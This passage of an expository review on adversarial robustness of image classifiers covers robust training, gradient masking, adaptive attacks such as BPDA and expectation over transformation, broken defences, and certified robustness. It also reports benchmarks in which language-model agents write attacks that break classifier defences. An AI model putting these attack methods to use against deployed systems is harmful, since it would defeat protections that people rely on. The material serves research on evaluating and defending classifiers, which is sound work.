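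CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, to generate more. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With real images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Generated images alone gave almost the same result.

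### Scaling laws and the human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind used for language models:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The exponents are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. B and E both depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

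With good images, the best use of more computation was to increase network size (N) and the number of training images (D) at about the same rate. A hundred times more computation, for example, would call for a network about nine times larger and eleven times more images. By this standard, the 2023 record-holder was too large and was trained on too little data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, about one percentage point higher. The WideResNet-94-16 in the table was trained on 500 million images.

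The fitted curves also flatten out at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. This forecast is much less certain than the advice about network size. The best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the curves almost a billion times beyond the data, and they describe only WideResNets.

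To find out why there might be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The people classified about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

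The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Attacks on a robust network can therefore change the object people see, which is hard to describe as a change of texture alone. The small perturbations that fool ordinary networks do not have this effect.

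The match at 90% is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a small sample. The images they saw were optimised to fool the network, and images optimised to fool people might have lowered the raters' score. The study still shows that 100% is the wrong target at this budget. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### What MeanSparse adds after training

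Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved the same network without retraining it. They inserted an operation before each activation function. For a response a in a channel whose average over the training images is μ and whose standard deviation is σ, the output is

μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise

If μ is 0.5, σ is 1 and α is 0.2, a response of 0.6 becomes 0.5, but a response of 0.9 stays the same. The reasoning is that responses close to the average are common and carry little information about the image, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them. Replacing these responses with the average lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%, and raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

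There is a reason for suspicion. Inside the flattened range the gradient is zero, so MeanSparse masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran two further tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left an accuracy of 57.4% without MeanSparse and 60.3% with α at 0.2. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids perturbations which the flattening would cancel:

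| ResNet-18 | 50-step PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.20 | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.35 | 55.5% | 55.3% |

Most of the gain survived the adaptive attack, so it is probably real. But the attack still relied on gradients through the flattened ranges, where the gradient is zero, and the researchers did not run it on the record-holding network. The 75.28% is therefore less certain than the 73.71% it replaced. MeanSparse also does not work as a defence by itself, since a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached at most 0.01% accuracy at 8/255.

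### The leaders in 2026

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models that RobustBench listed in four categories. The newest model dated from 2024, and the MeanSparse network still ranked first on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Among results published elsewhere, a CNN that Stalder and colleagues combined with noise and bilateral filtering came close, with 74.32% robust accuracy, or 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that allows for randomness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 percentage points from a plug-in module, but on a ResNet-18 and under the paper's own set of attacks, so it does not compete with the leaders.

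The closest competing model is a transformer. Wu and colleagues trained their largest one for 10,000 epochs, and it reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the best CNN without MeanSparse, and the robust accuracy is only 0.31 points below the record. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, their transformer reached 82.5% clean and 44.1% robust accuracy, compared with 75.1% and 44.8% for the leading CNN with MeanSparse. On these small images, transformers are therefore clearly ahead in clean accuracy and CNNs slightly ahead in robust accuracy.

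On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, transformers have the best results. The top model in VanillaBench is a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, at 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger result that VanillaBench does not include. Its transformer, which has a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

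Training in two stages kept the computation manageable. The network first trained on billions of small images under a weak attack, then on far fewer full-sized images under a stronger one. In tests on a smaller transformer, starting with images of half the usual width cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

It is uncertain how much of the lead is due to the transformer design, because nobody has adversarially trained a CNN of that size on that many images. At similar sizes, the two designs perform similarly. In one test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the transformer Swin-L scored 62.3% and the CNN ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1%, a difference of 22 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to either design had a large effect, especially replacing a transformer's first step, which cuts the image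 into patches, with a few convolutional layers.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report the same network's accuracy with ordinary training. Bunzel collected these figures from published sources. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points lower on ImageNet than that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

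For CIFAR-10, 55 of the 96 comparisons are approximate because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact design. For instance, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The 41 exact matches give a similar average loss of 7.92 points, with a range of 2.2 to 15.8. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

The averages also include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best current methods lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the undefended WideResNet-40-8. However, many of the robust models trained on additional images, while most of the undefended ones did not. Ordinary training on the same images would probably have scored higher and increased the measured loss. The best undefended model of any design scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

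### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some kinds of data no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. In their example, each image has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, whose averages are slightly above zero in class 1 and slightly below zero in class −1. Together the weak features identify the class almost perfectly, but an attacker can use a small perturbation to shift all of them to the values typical of the other class.

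The attack makes an image from class 1 whose strong feature is correct indistinguishable from an unaltered image from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered images whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of the data, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of these images. It will do the same on the attacked images and get them wrong, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

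The proof is sound, but it does not show that photographs have this structure, or how large the loss would be if they did. Several results suggest that today's networks are well short of any such limit. When Wu and colleagues added generated images, clean and robust accuracy each rose by about 17 points. A network already at the limit could improve one only by giving up some of the other.

The gap between results on training and test images also suggests a shortage of data. One network that Amini and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 99.2% on the CIFAR-10 training images and an accuracy of 93.4% under attack. On test images, the figures were 93.3% and 73.9%, so robustness carried over to new images less well than clean accuracy did.

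Pang and colleagues instead argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness is at fault, because it requires the prediction to stay constant for every perturbation within the budget, even where the correct answer should change slightly. MixedNUTS (2024) combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and its clean accuracy of 95.2% is the highest of any CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In 2026, Stalder and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy for one CNN by adding their filter, although they think gradient masking may explain part of the gain in robust accuracy.

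In Bunzel's figures, average clean accuracy among robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, which suggests that much of the early loss was avoidable. Yet only two models in the collection beat their matched baselines, both by about 0.4 points, and one of those baselines is approximate. Some loss may be unavoidable at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the attack can turn one object into another. The average loss of 7.59 points does not estimate this unavoidable part, because that would require training robust and ordinary versions of the same network on the same images.

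### What the benchmark number leaves out

A robust accuracy of 75% applies to one norm and one budget. Amini and colleagues measured how a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fares at other budgets, without MeanSparse:

| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under Auto-PGD | 77.7% | 68.9% | 49.1% | 28.1% | 12.0% |

Accuracy declines steadily as perturbations grow, with no sudden drop at the budget used in training. The same design with ordinary training scored 4.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255, so adversarial training increases the perturbation needed to fool the classifier but does not eliminate the vulnerability. Part of the decline at 12/255 and 16/255 must come from images that people would no longer recognise either.

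Training against one norm gives only partial robustness to others. Wang and colleagues trained their transformer only against L-infinity attacks. It scored 70.4% against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, nearly the same as its L-infinity result, but 46.7% against L1 attacks with a budget of 75. L1 attacks limit the sum of all the changes, so this budget is tiny when spread over a whole image, but it lets an attacker switch 75 colour values from one extreme to the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard under all three norms and reports serious failures that the standard test had missed. Its largest L-infinity budget is 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, which is so large that failure there is little evidence of weakness.

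Attackers need not keep their changes within limits set by any of these norms. For example, small coloured patches defeated the adversarially trained Feature Denoising network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks withstand changes to an image's structure but not to its colours.

A high score also does not mean that a network classifies objects as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested two CNNs and two transformers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They used an image generator and an evolutionary search to make 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

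Each of the four networks agreed with the human choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The design fixed the average at 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture gave opposite answers and a person had to agree with exactly one of them. The result shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust models that had not been used to make them. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models reached a little over half of the above-chance agreement found between participants. The search selected these pictures for causing disagreement between robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary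 photographs. Even so, a network can resist small perturbations and still classify objects by features that people do not use.

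## Tests adapted to defences that filter or randomise the input

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed to train a network, so researchers have looked for less demanding defences that leave the classifier largely as it is. Most of these alter the image before it reaches the classifier to try to remove the perturbation. Some discard fine surface detail, so they also provide a test of the texture explanation. However, many reported gains in robust accuracy appeared because the attacks used in testing had stopped working properly, and researchers had to learn to distinguish these gains from real ones.

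### How the defences are meant to work

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step set for its frequency. If the step is 10, strengths of 41 and 44 both become 40, so a perturbation that raises a wave's strength from 41 to 44 disappears. The steps are usually largest for high frequencies, where people notice errors least.

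Smoothing filters replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so faint changes of opposite sign mostly cancel. A bilateral filter smooths within surfaces but preserves strong edges. Random resizing gives each image a new size and a border of random width, so a perturbation computed in advance no longer lines up with the network's filters. Adding random noise has a similar purpose.

Stalder and colleagues point out that a learned denoiser, a network trained to restore corrupted images, can itself be attacked. Purification by a diffusion model first adds enough noise to mask the perturbation. The model then removes the noise in many small steps and fills in detail like that in its training photographs.

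Defensive distillation changes the training instead of the image. Developers train one network with its scores divided by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. They then train a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% dog. When the second network is in use, they set the temperature back to 1. Training on these probabilities instead of single labels was supposed to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

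In practice, defensive distillation mainly enlarged the classifier's scores until the gradient rounded to zero, a problem that Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided. At a temperature of 100, for example, two classes with probabilities of 90% and 10% must have scores about 220 apart. At a temperature of 1, the same gap gives the less likely class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

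### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial perturbations in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The rounding in JPEG compression has this effect, because its output stays constant under most small changes and then jumps.
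- **Stochastic gradients** differ from one run to the next because the defence is random. A single run may give a poor estimate of the average.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through many steps in a row. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a test has gone wrong:

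1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so no classifier should survive.
4. Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
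5. A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.

All five signs indicate that the attack is searching badly. Their absence does not show that a defence works, because an attack can show none of them and still miss many adversarial examples.

### Approximating and averaging the gradient

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence, and two techniques account for much of the work. The first deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Let g be such a step, for example JPEG compression, and f the classifier's loss. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but in the backward calculation treats g as if it had left the image unchanged:

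∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works because these defences are meant to return a picture nearly identical to the input. Raising a pixel by 3 levels raises the compressed pixel by about 3 on average, even if rounding hides the change in some places. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward calculation as well was much less effective, because the attack then no longer targets the defended network.

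For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here each tᵢ is one random version of the transformation. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the rate in a single run varies with a standard deviation of 1. One run gives the right sign 54% of the time, an average of 20 runs 67% of the time, and an average of 100 runs 84% of the time. Even 54% helps when an image has thousands of values, but an attack that uses too few runs will make a random defence look stronger than it is.

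### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. The accuracies below are for each defence without any adversarial training its designers had proposed to add. The budget was about 8/255 unless the table gives another one, but the third and seventh defences had L2 budgets instead.

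| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of on-off switches | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detecting attacks from the network's internal responses | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0% |
| Randomly dropping responses inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable ones with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
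| Replacing the image with the nearest one a generator can make | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from another network | CIFAR-10, about 4/255 | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and partly broke the seventh, the generator defence. Adversarial training with PGD showed none of the warning signs of masked gradients, and its results under the new attacks were consistent with its designers' claims.

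In 2017 almost nobody tested new defences with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences, using only known techniques. Most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline model. The designers of 12 of them accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

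The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had picked a loss that does not measure whether the attack succeeds. For example, a network might give one altered picture of a cat 40% cat, 30% dog and 30% truck, and another 45% cat, 50% dog and 5% truck. The cross-entropy loss is higher for the first (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second fools the network, so an attack that maximises this loss may move away from a success. The margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class does not have this problem.

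One of the 13 defences was designed to mask gradients. It kept only the k largest responses in each layer and set the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image changed which responses were kept and made the output jump. In cases like this, a black-box attack can do better than one that follows the gradient, because the black-box attack compares outputs at points some distance apart.

Combining defences did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that ensembles of weak detectors and filters were not much harder to fool than their components. Tramèr and colleagues later found that several defences made adversarial training less effective. If a defence hampers the attack that generates the training images, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

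### Diffusion purification and other random defences

Diffusion purification seemed to be an exception for several years. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, quote a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure, the best-known version, at a budget of 8/255. This figure was measured with the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness, and it is close to the best results of adversarial training.

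Later tests overturned such figures. According to the literature review in *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. A separate framework, DiffHammer, gave the same result. Earlier evaluations had used faulty gradients through the very long chain of denoising calculations, and averaging many faulty gradients does not correct them.

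The earlier tests had also purified each attacked image only once. An image that fools the network on 20% of runs will usually be classified correctly in a single run and so counted as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one wrong answer. A majority vote over many runs would stop this attack, but Kassis and colleagues found that the majority-vote versions collapsed too.

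The simpler transformations are no more robust in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on images of web-shop pages read by AI agents, using visible perturbations. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with Gaussian noise. An attacker who knew the defence and used BPDA and averaging reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

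Habibi and colleagues' defence has one of the highest reported figures on CIFAR-10, 76.63%, without adversarial training or purification. Their network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators, which start in random states and pull neighbouring units towards the same state. They averaged gradients over 20 runs and checked for masking with black-box attacks, transfer attacks and longer runs of PGD. These checks are sensible, but they are all general-purpose attacks, and many of the 13 defences broken in 2020 had survived similar ones. Another group needs to test the defence with an adaptive attack before its result can be ranked with those of adversarial training.

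### Gaussian noise with bilateral filtering

In a June 2026 study, Stalder and colleagues combine two of the methods that need the least computation. They add Gaussian noise to every colour value and then apply a bilateral filter several times, during both training and use. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, almost six times the usual budget of 8.

The argument for combining a filter with random noise is that an attack that defeats one may fail against the other. A filter shrinks the perturbation, so it fails if the region of wrong answers extends close to the image. Noise moves the altered image in a random direction, which helps if that region is a thin filament but not if it is a thick ball. The supporting proofs assume a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, and Stalder and colleagues accept that no real filter does this.

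The first tests of the parts used EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, without adversarial training. "Auto-PGD" here means a ten-step L-infinity attack that uses one run of the noise per step. The averaging attack takes 50 steps and uses two runs per step.

| CIFAR-10, budget about 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG compression | 70.0% | 12.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
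| Bilateral filter, 10 times | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter 10 times | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then filter 50 times in use | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Under Auto-PGD, the filter alone added 0.8 points and the noise alone added 25.3, but together they added 36.3. The combination also added more than the sum of the separate gains under the averaging attack, at 18.7 points compared with 12.8.

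The averaging attack removed about half of the apparent robustness of noise with ten filters. Some of this drop comes from the extra steps, since the adversarially trained network, which contains no randomness, also fell from 48.1% to 40.3%. The attack used only two runs per step, so a more thorough one would probably lower the figures for noise further.

A single step of FGSM also did more damage than ten steps of Auto-PGD to all three networks in the table that add noise, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, though not to another network that filtered the image before adding noise. FGSM did more damage to the adversarially trained network too, so the ten-step attack may just have been too weak, but 36.5% is a generous estimate in either case.

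### Adding the preprocessor to adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues then trained WideResNets adversarially with the noise and filter in place. The averaging version of AutoAttack matters only for the networks with noise.

| Network | Without preprocessor | With it, standard AutoAttack | With it, averaging AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
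| WideResNet-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The first three baselines are their own and scored lower than published results for the same settings, for reasons they could not find. The gains in those rows may therefore be overstated. The last baseline is a published result from a network trained on three times as many generated images. Over that baseline, the gain is 2.9 points under the standard test and 1.6 under the averaging test, but clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower.

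The WideResNet-82-12 with the preprocessor scores higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network (73.7%) under the standard test, but lower under the test better suited to random defences. The saving in computation is more convincing than the claimed record, since training took about 35% of the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor helped most against L2 attacks and large perturbation budgets, neither of which the network had been trained against. They suspect that some of the gain comes from gradient masking by the bilateral filter. To check, they wrote an adaptive attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. Under this attack, the unusually large gains at high budgets disappeared, but the preprocessor still helped. They conclude that much of the improvement is real.

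That attack assumes that filtering the noise-free image gives the average output of the whole preprocessor. This would be true of a linear filter, but a bilateral filter weights neighbouring pixels by how similar they are to the central one. In a plain grey area, all the neighbours are identical and count fully. After noise is added, they typically differ by about 65 levels, and the first filter gives such a neighbour a weight of about 4%. The attack therefore optimises against a different function from the one the network uses. Averaging many runs through the real noise and filter would be a better test.

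Masking could also have weakened the training. Stalder and colleagues say the filter and noise hinder the PGD attack used to generate training images, which is the problem Tramèr and colleagues described. If so, a better training attack might make the combination stronger than these results suggest.

### What the filter alone implies about texture

The filter-only result is the most relevant to texture. Stalder and colleagues chose a bilateral filter partly because it smooths surfaces while preserving shape, which people rely on. Filtering alone raised accuracy under attack only from 0.2% to 1.0%. Smoothing should have made gradient attacks much less effective if they worked mainly by changing fine surface texture.

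The filter can erase fine patterns. If alternate columns of a grey patch are raised and lowered by 8 levels, the first pass with the CIFAR-10 settings reduces the change to about 2 levels, and the second reduces it to less than 1. But an attacker who computes gradients through the filter can choose a perturbation that survives it, such as a broad change of brightness or a shift along an edge. Masking cannot explain the result, because masking makes a defence look stronger than it is, and this one looks almost useless. JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, did no better, at 0.6%.

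The network was also trained on filtered images and, without an attack, classified 69.0% of them correctly. It could do this without the finest surface detail, but it was still about as easy to fool as before. Removing fine texture is therefore not enough to make a CNN robust on CIFAR-10, which counts against the texture argument's conclusion that relying less on texture would make networks robust.

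Texture could still play a smaller role. The filter does not remove high-contrast patterns, such as a zebra's stripes, and CIFAR-10 images are too small to show much fur or fabric. On ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255, the filter alone raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 10.9% to 27.0%. This could mean that fine texture matters more in detailed photographs, or only that the filter weakens many kinds of small perturbation there. Stronger noise alone raised accuracy to 38.2%, and adding the filter brought no further gain (37.9%).

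### Language-model agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. A language-model agent might automate them by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 75 implementations of defences, 51 from researchers' public code and 24 from a Google course that had rewritten known defences as clear exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the network's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy within the budget.

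The agent worked through four stages. The table shows for how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 version, completed each stage.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out FGSM successfully | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack successfully | 11 |

Most failures happened before any attack began. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Agents that reached the last stage never found a way to deal with masked gradients that pointed in the wrong direction.

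The version published in July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, includes a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had broken 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so the newer model's advantage was mostly in handling untidy research code.

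These percentages are probably far below what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms that attacked language models more effectively than over 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining known ideas. Attacking an image classifier is a different task, but there too the agent gets a score after every attempt and can try to improve it. Even in early 2025, a full attempt on one defence cost between about $0.50 and $4, so researchers could afford to run one on every new defence before publishing its robust accuracy.

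## Proofs of robustness

Attacks can show that a network is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated radius changes how the network classifies a particular image. It covers every attack within that radius, including those not yet invented.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that calls a cat a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at the chosen radius. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% and an accuracy of 75% under an attack with the same norm and radius,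 its robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. For the 15% of images that make up the difference, researchers have neither an adversarial example nor a proof of robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificates come from adding noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, called the base classifier, and build a new one from it:

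1. Make many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Label every copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label.

Suppose the base classifier gives the leading class to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. The majority answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

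R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the noise level is 0.5, the lower bound for the leading class is 0.9 and the upper bound for all others is 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is half the noise level times the difference between the terms, which is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers that give the leading class 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the movement. In the example, this boundary lies 0.64 from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards it reduces the leading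 class's share to 75%, and moving it 0.64 reduces the share to 50%, where the majority disappears. They also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Randomised smoothing has a proof of robustness, unlike the noise defences that failed under adaptive attack. Averaging over the noise does not help an attacker defeat the guarantee, because the guarantee already applies to the classifier's average prediction under noise. The theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it applies to CNNs of any size.

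### Sampling error and cost

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so researchers have to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If 9,100 of 10,000 copies receive the label "cat", the bound is about 90%, but if 91 of 100 do, it is less than 80%. With noise of 0.5, this difference reduces the radius from 0.64 to less than 0.42.

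Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this too high for security-critical uses. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

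The base classifier must also recognise very noisy pictures. A noise level of 0.5 means a standard deviation of about 127 brightness levels, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Their best ImageNet network at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the best network had a certified accuracy of 12% and a clean accuracy of 44%.

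### Why certificates and benchmark scores are not comparable

An L2 radius of 0.64 covers large changes if the attacker alters only a few values, such as a change of 163 brightness levels to one colour value. But an L-infinity attacker can change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image at once. Equal changes to all of them stay within the L2 radius only if each is smaller than 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.42/255, which is less than half a brightness level. Values in ordinary 8-bit images can only change by whole levels, so the L-infinity guarantee covers no changes to these images.

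The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label, sampling error limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in most studies, no image can get a certificate that covers the whole budget. A certified accuracy of 64% at an L2 radius of 1.0 therefore can't be ranked against a robust accuracy of 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255, because the two figures cover different sets of perturbations and only the first is proven.

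### Denoising before the vote

Training a classifier on heavy noise lowers its accuracy. Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, without further training. They matched the noise to the corresponding stage of the diffusion process and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Classifiers did better on these estimates than on images denoised through the full sequence of steps. They suspect that each further step adds new noise and so destroys information. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best.

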